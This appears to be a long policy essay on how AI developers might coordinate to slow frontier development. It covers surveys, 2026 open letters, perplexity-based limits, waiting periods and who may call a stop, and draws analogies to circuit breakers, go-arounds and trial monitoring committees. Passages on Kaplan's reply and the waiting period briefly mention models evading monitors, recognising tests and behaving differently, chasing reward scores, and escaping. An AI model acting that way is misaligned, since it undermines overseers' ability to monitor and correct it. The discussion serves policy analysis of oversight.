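Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked respondents for their own views, not for their guesses about what colleagues think. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher put a 5 per cent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe, according to Fortune (2026). The figure rose to 10 per cent when the question was about losing control of advanced systems. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 77 per cent of the experts surveyed agreed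 that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43 per cent also thought people overstate those risks. Neither result shows how many would approve of a stop, since a researcher can worry about a danger and still think stopping is the wrong response.

Researchers may misjudge one another's views, though the evidence is slight. Tech Brew (2025) quotes another survey's conclusion that researchers' wide range of views was being drowned out by "the loud voices of a few powerful people". Anyone who judged the field by those voices would get it wrong, but the quoted conclusion is about whose views get heard, not what researchers believe about their colleagues.

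AIWI, a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has worked with Coventry University to design an anonymous survey of staff at six frontier developers. The survey's listed topics include the barriers to speaking up and how companies evaluate concerns. They don't include what staff believe their colleagues think about stopping, but a couple of extra questions could cover this.

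### How hidden agreement becomes public

Readers of a survey report learn what the others think, but they may still wonder whether the others have seen the report and believe it. Agreement becomes common knowledge when everyone knows of it, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. A signed open letter can create common knowledge quickly, because signatories see one another's names and know that their colleagues and employers see them too.

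Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink (1998) describe what may happen next in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*. People with strong views about proper conduct, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade some states to adopt a new norm. Once enough have, the rest join quickly, often because they want to be seen as respectable members of the international community. Eventually the norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone debates it. The tipping point rarely comes before about a third of states have adopted the norm. Support for a ban on anti-personnel landmines reached roughly a third, about 60 states, in May 1997, and the number of supporting states doubled by the end of the year.

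Which states join also matters, because some are critical: the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. AI has only a handful of leading developers and nearly all of them are critical, so a third of the field could agree to stop without much reducing the danger.

### The letters of 2023 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause made concern about AI widely known, but it also showed that hardly anyone expected a pause. *Why They're Worried* (2023), based on interviews with people who signed the letter, reports that many sympathised with the call but none were strongly confident that it was realistic. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, a few months later.

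The letter may also have had less hidden support inside the companies than its writers hoped. Amodei writes that pausing "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. The models of 2023 were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive people in significant ways, so he thinks researchers would have learned little about controlling more dangerous ones. He wrote this three years later, as head of a company that hadn't paused. But if other executives thought the same, the labs kept going because they disagreed with the letter as well as because they distrusted their rivals.

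In July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of frontier developers published the next letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed.

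| | 2023 letter | July 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who organised or signed it | A think tank, with tens of thousands of signatories | More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers |
| What it asked for | An immediate six-month pause by all labs | Government support for tools to slow development later |
| Companies' response | No lab paused | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called the letter strong evidence that support for averting catastrophe was "stronger than we thought". He wrote that so many people could sign because the letter asked only for preparations, avoided the words "pause" and "slowdown", and didn't spell out the full extent of the danger.

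That breadth makes a signature hard to interpret. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes comments from signatories who disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take.

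The signatories were also a small share of staff. They made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's, according to counts that thezvi reproduces, which take the size of each workforce from LinkedIn. Those workforces include many people who don't build models, and an employee who didn't sign may have disagreed, not heard of the letter or feared the consequences. Some employees were certainly wary, because 267 of the 1,134 signatories in an unofficial copy of the list from 28 July by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, were anonymous. That is almost a quarter, even though two of the largest employers had endorsed the letter or were about to.

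Several signatories blamed incentives, and none suggested in their published comments that people had simply misread one another. In a comment quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms*, Shantanu Jain of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries gain by accelerating even if that is bad for humanity. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that nobody was willing to stop alone. If they are right, showing that many people want to slow down will help only where it also changes what each company expects its rivals to do.

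Gold's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, while Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond. By the end of July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a consensus that AI might soon have to slow down but that no lab could risk doing so alone. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

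### Whether anyone has paid for agreeing

Over nine hours on 12 September 2026, the heads of four rival laboratories publicly supported a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei published his essay calling for a slowdown at 10 in the morning, and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30. That evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said that the details needed working through.

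One can read this as a norm forming. Executives who favour a slower pace no longer have to wonder whether they are alone, and a company can endorse one without looking weak or eccentric. Even Mark Zuckerberg cited Meta's delay of its Muse model when explaining why he rejected a coordinated slowdown. Finnemore and Sikkink note that norms lead people to justify their conduct, and Zuckerberg seems to have expected to be asked to justify his.

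On a sceptical reading, agreement means little until someone gives something up to act on it. Musk's three words did not commit his company to anything, and endorsing a slowdown can bring praise from the public and from worried staff. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture (rules written to suit the companies they govern) or an election-season trick. The newsletter writer Alberto reports that others saw a marketing ploy ahead of Anthropic's stock-market launch, though he thinks Amodei is mostly honest.

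Some speakers did give something up. Anthropic committed to admitting embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with employee-like access, and OpenAI promised to match this. Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Fortune reported that both companies had also taken steps to pause training, partly in response to growing concern, including the July letter. The letter's effect is hard to separate from the effect of the attack on Hugging Face, which would have alarmed OpenAI even without the letter. Admitting evaluators means giving up some privacy, but it doesn't have to slow a company down, and a chief executive may have several reasons to delay going public.

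Bicchieri's definition of a norm requires people to expect both that others will comply and that others think they should. By the autumn of 2026, the letter and the endorsements had given developers good reason to believe that their rivals favoured slowing down. Developers had much weaker reason to believe that their rivals would actually do it. That expectation grows when companies see a rival stop despite the disadvantage to itself.

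One way to make individual support convincing is to attach a personal risk to it. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes that researchers promise to leave capability work for some months if enough colleagues at every frontier laboratory promise the same. A website would publish the running totals but keep the names secret until the threshold was reached. The paper acknowledges that participants could lose their jobs, and that those in the United States on an H-1B work visa would then have 60 days to find another sponsor. The first step would be to ask laboratory staff in a survey whether they would accept any version of the pledge. This would be more informative than another survey about how worried they are.

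By late November some staff wanted much more than pacing. Mills, citing more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful unreleased models. Some said the companies should stop training new models altogether, while others thought the problems could be fixed. Staff also told her they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us" and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model to allow for more security.

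The sources were unnamed and weren't a random sample, so their accounts can't establish what share of staff want to stop. They do suggest that the obstacle inside these companies has changed. In November 2026, an employee who favours stopping has plenty of evidence that colleagues agree, but the decision still belongs to executives whose priorities many of those colleagues distrust.

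## Choosing what triggers the stop

An executive who halts a project on their own judgement has to explain the decision to people who may suspect the project is failing. That is much easier if the company, or better still the whole field, announced beforehand what would trigger a stop.

The investor in the earlier example put the chance that a stopped project was failing at 71 per cent. If every project must stop on reaching a published threshold, and sound projects reach it as often as failing ones, that chance falls to 20 per cent, the same as for any project in the field. The investor then learns nothing about the company from the stop.

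People may also suspect that a company has stopped because it did something wrong. When Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model in November 2026, Amodei said the delay "was not due to any safety or security incidents", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A company that stopped because it had reached a published threshold could point to the threshold instead.

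This protection depends on strong companies reaching the trigger as well as weak ones. A capability threshold is a good trigger because the first company to reach it has shown that its model is among the best. A company that stops after an accident still looks at fault, so accidents make poor triggers.

Choosing a trigger months ahead also lets people argue about it when they have less to lose, because they don't yet know whose project it will stop. Thiokol's engineers had to argue for delaying Challenger's launch the evening before it was scheduled.

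### Four kinds of trigger

A measured threshold, an incident, a calendar date or an expert's judgement can trigger a stop, and each fails in a different way.

| Trigger | False alarms | Missed dangers | Gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured threshold | Frequent if the threshold is low or the measurement is noisy | Anything the test doesn't measure | Participants distort the measurement or stay just short of the threshold |
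| Incident | Few, because something has already gone wrong | Everything before the first accident, which could be the worst one | Participants hide incidents or call them minor |
| Calendar date | Every stop that falls when nothing is wrong | Dangers that arise between dates | The date is hard to dodge, but participants can rush before it and sprint afterwards |
| Expert judgement | Depends on how cautious the experts are | Dangers the experts have grown used to | Managers put pressure on the experts or pick compliant ones |

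Formula One's summer factory shutdown follows the calendar, while airlines use measured thresholds, telling pilots to abandon an approach that isn't stable by a set height. Some AI developers have named dangerous capabilities in advance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use biological or chemical weapons. Developers then have to decide which test result would show that a model can do this.

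False alarms are hard to avoid when the danger is rare. Suppose 10 of every 200 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones but also flags 10 per cent of the safe ones. It will flag nine dangerous models and 19 safe ones, so about two thirds of the stops will be unnecessary. Raising the test's threshold would reduce unnecessary stops but let more dangerous models through.

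Noisy measurements make this worse. The research group METR measures AI models by how long their hardest tasks would take a human programmer. In early 2026 it estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). If the trigger had been 10 hours, nobody could have said with confidence whether the model had reached it.

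How many false alarms people will tolerate depends largely on how long each stop lasts. A company may accept several needless week-long stops but not one that lasts a year. A sensitive test can therefore trigger a short stop, during which experts decide whether a longer one is necessary.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

US share prices fell by more than a fifth on 19 October 1987. American exchanges then adopted circuit breakers, which halt all trading when prices fall by a set amount. Since 2013 they have been based on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close. It stops for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13 per cent, and the market closes for the day at 20 per cent. The first two thresholds don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

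In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, the index fell by 7 per cent on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, and trading halted each time. The fall didn't reach 13 per cent on any of those days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended and seemed to have calmed the market. The group was judging its own industry's system, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. On 16 March the index kept falling after trading resumed and closed 12 per cent down. But no official had to decide that morning whether prices had fallen far enough to stop trading, so nobody could accuse an official of panicking.

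The early US rules set their thresholds in points of the Dow Jones average, so as share prices rose, a smaller percentage fall was enough to halt trading. On 27 October 1997 trading halted when the Dow had fallen 350 points and again at 550, a drop of only about 7 per cent, which closed the market early. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

China's circuit breaker took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move closed the market for the day. Prices fell through both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. They fell through both again on 7 January, and the market closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute halt. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. Its spokesman said that the circuit breaker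 hadn't been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, and he mentioned a magnet effect.

In the magnet effect, traders who expect a halt hurry to sell before it, and their selling pushes prices towards the threshold. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam modelled this in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). The Chinese thresholds seem especially prone to the effect. Once trading resumed after the first halt, prices had to fall only another two percentage points for trading to stop until the next day. In the United States, they must fall another six points after the first halt, and that triggers only another 15-minute halt. Chinese share prices had also fallen by more than 5 per cent on several days the previous summer, so a fall of that size was not exceptional.

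Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which limited how far each share could move in a day. They found that prices accelerated clearly towards the upper limit but only weakly towards the lower one, the one that matters in a panic. Abad and Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a share that reached its limit went into a short auction. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modelled a market-wide halt. In their model, prices become much more volatile near the threshold and so more likely to reach it, and they found some support for this in market data. The Spanish result would make sense if people rush less when the stop is short, but the markets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

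An AI developer nearing a threshold could rush in the same way if crossing it meant a six-month halt. A series of short, widely spaced stops would give it less reason to rush.

### A limit based on how well models predict text

On 22 November 2026, Jakub Pachocki proposed in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the whole AI industry agree on common limits based on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard.

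Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Researchers test it on text it has not seen in training and record the probability p it gave to each token that actually came next. The average of −ln(p) is the model's loss, also known as log-perplexity, and perplexity is e raised to that power. For example, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

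Pachocki published OpenAI's scores on its own internal code. The November figure comes from a Chinese-language report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The perplexities below assume natural logarithms, which are usual for this measure.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Capability that Pachocki links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
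| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.1 | None named |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

He argues that new capabilities emerge as this number falls, though nobody can predict which ones. Ordinary benchmarks become useless once models solve nearly every problem in them, but perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it could serve as an early warning. He thinks they may need that warning soon, because as early as 2027 AI could produce many improvements in pretraining, faster than researchers can improve monitoring. The unreleased model's loss was 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's latest release. Another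 drop of that size would bring the loss to the edge of the range where he expects the next surprises.

The proposal isn't yet a usable trigger. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. He also didn't settle what developers must achieve before going further. His one example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works for signs of misbehaviour. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that he didn't explain who would verify the milestone.

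Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses. One is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach, since some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that floor, each small improvement in loss will bring a larger gain in intelligence, so later limits would have to be closer together than early ones.

### Why the companies' scores don't match

Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 150, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.60. A rule that stops any model whose loss falls below 0.70 per token would stop the second model but not the first.

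Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argued that the proposed limits would penalise Anthropic, which uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Several OpenAI employees answered that the post suggesting the limits wasn't a specific proposal and the figures would be easy to adjust. He replied in effect that rivals shouldn't have to explain why a rule needs adjusting to be fair. An unadjusted number from one competitor can look like an attempt to slow the others, whatever the intent.

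The adjustment is simple. As Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggested, companies can divide the total loss by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every model. They would still need to use the same text. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which is directly comparable with OpenAI's scores because it uses the same tokens and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its test data.

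Comparing Anthropic's losses directly with OpenAI's can be misleading. Anthropic has published a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1, from March 2023, which on OpenAI's scale would put that early model far beyond the 0.68 to 0.70 range. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the two companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared.

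### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published those figures on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes OpenAI's disclosure and calls loss an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

The first is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule to stop at a loss of 0.89 or lower would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

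The index is Anthropic's version, and the company tested Claude models in their best internal set-up but OpenAI's models in their public set-up. This difference could distort comparisons between the two companies, but not among OpenAI's models. Two other analyses support the same conclusion. thezvi notes that OpenAI's pretraining score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its products improved enormously. METR, in an analysis cited by 机器之心, found that OpenAI's loss had fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026 than before, with no similar acceleration in the capabilities index.

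Pachocki had already conceded that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capabilities without lowering perplexity. So the two scientists largely agree about the facts but disagree about whether perplexity should be the main measure.

The second drawback Kaplan raises is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for hitting a target on it. A developer could change the last phase of pretraining, or add a second objective, so that the loss looked worse while the finished product worked just as well. Customers don't buy a model for its loss, so the developer would lose almost no sales. To look weaker on a capabilities index, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor might catch the lie. Davidmanheim thinks most other measures would be easier to game than perplexity, but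 agrees that a developer could deliberately worsen its score on a given dataset.

The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone might make AI more dangerous. Developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models, and a badly designed reward can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave. Anthropic ran an automated test for misaligned behaviour on four models that had gone through its later training stages together. Lower scores are better on this test. The smallest model, Haiku 5.5, did worst at 3.19, and the largest, Fable 5.2, did best at 2.67. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.79.

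Four models from one company are weak evidence that stronger pretraining makes models safer. Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Kaplan partly accepts one argument for OpenAI's position, that models with lower loss can do more reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a chain-of-thought monitor to read. But he expects the monitors to improve along with the models, and thinks it would be riskier to restrict pretraining while leaving reinforcement learning unrestricted.

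Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and combine it with measures taken after training:

- a general capability score, such as the Epoch index
- tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it
- a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how far humans remain involved.

Embedded evaluators would check the results on unreleased models. This combination would miss less than perplexity alone, but it would be harder to turn into a trigger because developers would have to agree whether one bad result is enough to start a stop or several are needed. A model that recognises a test of evasion may also behave differently in it, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests.

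Neither scientist relies on computing power, the measure that some AI laws use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. Better methods have made each operation count for more, the reverse of what happened to the Dow's points. Since June 2026 Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, which would work only until methods improved enough for frontier models to fall below it too.

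### A waiting period after every new model

A stop can also apply to every new frontier model, so that nobody has to decide which ones are dangerous. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help make future models more capable. As part of a wider legislative plan, he also proposed a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

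The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps build a better one, which then does the same. Amodei thinks AI can't yet build its successor without people but may be able to soon. According to The Straits Times, METR had reported earlier that month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Amodei argues that even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

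The effect of a wait depends on how long each generation takes to build. If building a new model takes 180 days, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 8 per cent. If AI cut the work to 14 days, the same wait would double the cycle. However fast the work became, a 14-day wait would allow at most about 26 generations a year, and a 60-day wait about six. So the rule restrains developers only slightly now but would restrain them much more if progress became explosive, when people would have the least time to react.

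Outsiders have little reason to see such a wait as a sign of weakness or guilt, because it follows every frontier model. This means harmless models are delayed too, though the developer can use the time for safety tests. The wait also leaves some dangers in place, since the previous model can keep helping with research and the new one can still escape or attack someone. A developer could also avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor update.

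The exemptions are harder to police. Anthropic allows the new model to work on alignment, security and other safety research during the wait, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides what counts as safety research. A model that finds a more reliable way to train AI, for instance, could be doing safety and capability research at once. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address a similar problem in limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research escape the limit. If Anthropic did the same, it would lose some useful safety work during the 14 days but have fewer borderline cases to argue about.

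Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the perplexity proposal, preferred delays of this kind to limits on which models a company may train. He argued that researchers can keep discovering better methods under a limit on models, so progress may jump once the limit ends. His first choice was a cap on computing power.

### A checklist for a usable trigger

Anyone proposing a trigger should be able to answer these questions before the first stop:

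- Would two outsiders with the same evidence agree on whether a participant has reached it?
- Do strong participants reach it as often as struggling ones?
- How many harmless cases will it stop, and is the stop short enough for people to accept that?
- What would a participant lose by distorting the measurement or relabelling its work?
- Does coming close to the trigger give anyone a reason to speed up?
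- Has everyone agreed what must be true before work resumes?
- When will someone check that the threshold still means what it meant at the start?

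## Deciding who may call a stop, and protecting them

When a project reaches its trigger, someone still has to stop it, and that person's pay or reputation often depends on continuing. An organisation can give the power to call a stop to the people doing the work, to a separate internal group such as a safety department, or to an independent committee.

| Who may stop | What they know | What pressure they face |
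|---|---|---|
| The person doing the work | Sees the problem first and in most detail, but may have grown used to it | The schedule, colleagues, pride in coping, and managers who control pay and promotion |
| A separate internal function | Can compare results across teams, but relies on those teams to report them | Little from the task itself, but its staff answer to executives who want the product |
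| An independent committee | Sees only the data it receives, usually at intervals | Little commercial pressure if members have no stake, though the organisation may pay them and control their access |

How quickly a danger develops limits who can call a stop. Pilots have seconds to break off a landing, so no committee could decide for them, but a clinical trial lasts for months or years, which gives a committee time to meet.

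### Breaking off a landing

In a go-around, the pilots stop descending, add power and climb away, then try again or fly to another airport. Airlines generally require one if the approach isn't stable by a set height. Under criteria that the Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, recommended in 2000, an approach is stable when

- the aircraft is on the correct flight path and needs only small corrections to stay there
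- its speed is no lower than the reference landing speed and no more than 20 knots above it
- it is descending at no more than 1,000 feet a minute
- its landing gear, flaps and power are set for landing
- the crew have finished their briefings and checklists.

The aircraft must meet all the criteria for a stabilized approach by 1,000 feet above the ground when the pilots are relying on instruments, or by 500 feet in clear weather. Under no-fault policies, many airlines also promise not to discipline pilots for going around, even if it proves unnecessary. Often either pilot may call for a go-around, so a junior first officer can stop a captain's landing.

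Pilots therefore have a clear trigger, good information, the authority to act and a promise of protection, yet they seldom stop. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the Foundation, found that only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches end in a go-around. Up to 4 per cent of approaches are unstable. At that upper rate, 10,000 approaches would include 400 unstable ones, and crews would break off about 12. A Foundation study of 16 years of accidents in which aircraft ran off the runway found that a go-around could have prevented 83 per cent of them.

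Researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots around the world to find out why pilots continue unstable approaches. Some had both gone around and landed from an unstable approach in the previous five years. The researchers randomly chose which event each of these pilots described, so that they weren't simply comparing cautious pilots with bold ones.

Pilots who described a landing had perceived much less danger, rating the risk from the instability at 2.4 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.2 among those who described a go-around. The pilots who landed named their own experience as the strongest influence on their decision, and many thought their company's criteria were unrealistic. Peer pressure influenced them somewhat more than it did the go-around group, but neither group felt much pressure from the company. In hindsight, the pilots who landed were far more likely to think they had made the wrong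 decision.

Only 3 to 7 per cent of pilots, depending on the group, said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, but no more than half said it reprimanded them for landing from an unstable approach. Pilots could therefore stop largely without fear of punishment, but the expectation that they would stop was weak. A pilot who knows that nearly everyone lands, and that managers seldom ask about it afterwards, has little reason to feel expected to stop. Blajev and Curtis call this a case of normalisation of deviance.

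The pilots may be partly right about the criteria. Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, and the survey couldn't separate the dangerous ones from the harmless ones. Going around also has risks, and crews reported that one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome. The Foundation accepted that its criteria might encourage go-arounds when the risk of landing was very low, and proposed new ones for a trial. But the approaches that pilots continue include the most dangerous ones, and low compliance is not inevitable, since a couple of airlines said privately that their crews complied nearly every time.

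Several of the remedies in the report would work outside aviation:

- An automatic alert can announce that the approach is unstable, so that nobody has to accuse a colleague of flying badly.
- A first officer can state a fact, such as the speed, which is easier to say to a captain than "this looks unsafe".
- Managers can ask about every unstable landing without punishing anyone, and set targets for compliance.
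- Crews can agree on exceptions before the descent. For example, a rule to go around unless the wheels touch down within seven seconds might allow ten on a long, dry runway.

Someone speaking up also seems to matter. Among pilots who went around, 56 per cent recalled someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. Pilots may remember a prompt better if they acted on it, but the gap is large.

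### Stop-work authority on the ground

Many industrial companies tell every worker that they may stop a job they think is unsafe. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) used interviews to study what helps and hinders workers who have this right. They found that stopping depends on procedures, technical conditions and the people around the worker, as well as the worker's own willingness, and concluded that the workplace has to support the use of this authority. The remark in their title suggests that workers often don't use it because they would still have a job to finish.

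A later study, *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (2021), found that a procedure could make crews consider stopping but seldom made them stop. Crews reasoned that if they couldn't follow the procedure, the next crew would probably face the same difficulty, so cancelling the job didn't seem to make anyone safer. They found the decision easy when they could treat it as choosing the best way to do the work. The researchers therefore suggest giving crews other methods that they can arrange themselves.

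These studies can't show how often workers stop, but their advice is practical. An engineer who can move a risky AI test to a better-isolated system faces an easier decision than one who can only cancel it.

### Toyota's cord and its imitations

At Toyota, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord beside the assembly line. A light and a tune summon the team leader while the line keeps moving. If they fix the problem before the car reaches the end of the work area, the line doesn't stop. Kazuhiro Mishina's 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, reported that a typical assembly worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Most calls therefore cause very little disruption, and workers get used to making them.

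Former workers at the General Motors plant in Fremont, California, told *This American Life* in 2010 that they could have been fired for stopping the line. GM closed the plant in 1982, and it reopened in 1984 as a joint venture managed by Toyota, with many of the same workers. John Shook, who worked on the venture for Toyota, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* (2010) that GM managers doubted it was wise to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota's managers replied that workers would be obliged to stop it. The plant's quality soon ranked among the best in GM, though the new rule on stopping the line was only one of many changes.

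Other factories copied the cord more easily than the habit of pulling it. In a 2007 BBC article, *The triumph of lean production*, Steve Schifferes reported that workers at Georgetown pulled the cord about 2,000 times a week, while those at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice. He blamed generations of mistrust between workers and managers. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences between the plants, but workers in a large truck factory surely noticed more than two problems a week.

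Workers won't trust the cord unless a team leader comes at once when they pull it. Otherwise, a worker who pulls it gets no help and may be blamed for a late truck.

### Safety departments

A separate safety department can ask for a stop without losing its own output, but it needs independence and access to the discussions where decisions are made. NASA had safety staff in 1986, but none took part in the discussion about cold weather the evening before Challenger's launch. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that safety staff at the centre responsible for the boosters reported to the managers whose work they were supposed to check.

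US airlines give their dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, a stronger position. A dispatcher and the captain share responsibility for deciding whether a flight may leave. Either can refuse, so the airline has to persuade two people who have different information.

### Committees that stop clinical trials

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. The sponsor, usually a drug company or public agency, doesn't see the results for each group either, but a data monitoring committee does. Its members are typically doctors and statisticians with no financial stake in the result, and a statistician outside the sponsor's team prepares their figures. They meet periodically and recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. The sponsor usually makes the final decision, but would find it very hard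 to defend ignoring their advice.

Looking at the data repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose a drug has no effect, and the committee would stop the trial for any result with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance. If it looked five times, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of stopping. Statisticians therefore set boundaries in advance, often very strict at first and looser later. Under one common scheme with five looks, the committee would stop at the first look only if chance would produce such a result no more than about five times in a million. Committees treat the boundaries as guides and also consider side effects and evidence from other trials.

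The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which the US National Institutes of Health sponsored, shows what such a committee can see. Some people who survive a heart attack have irregular heartbeats, which raise their risk of sudden death. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed encainide or flecainide to suppress these heartbeats, expecting to save lives. The trial's monitoring committee found more deaths among patients taking the drugs than among those taking a placebo, and in April 1989 the investigators stopped giving the two drugs. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3 per cent) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent).

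An individual doctor could hardly have noticed this, because the drugs did suppress the irregular beats and some heart patients were dying in both groups. Only someone comparing the groups could see the danger, and the committee's members had no product to defend.

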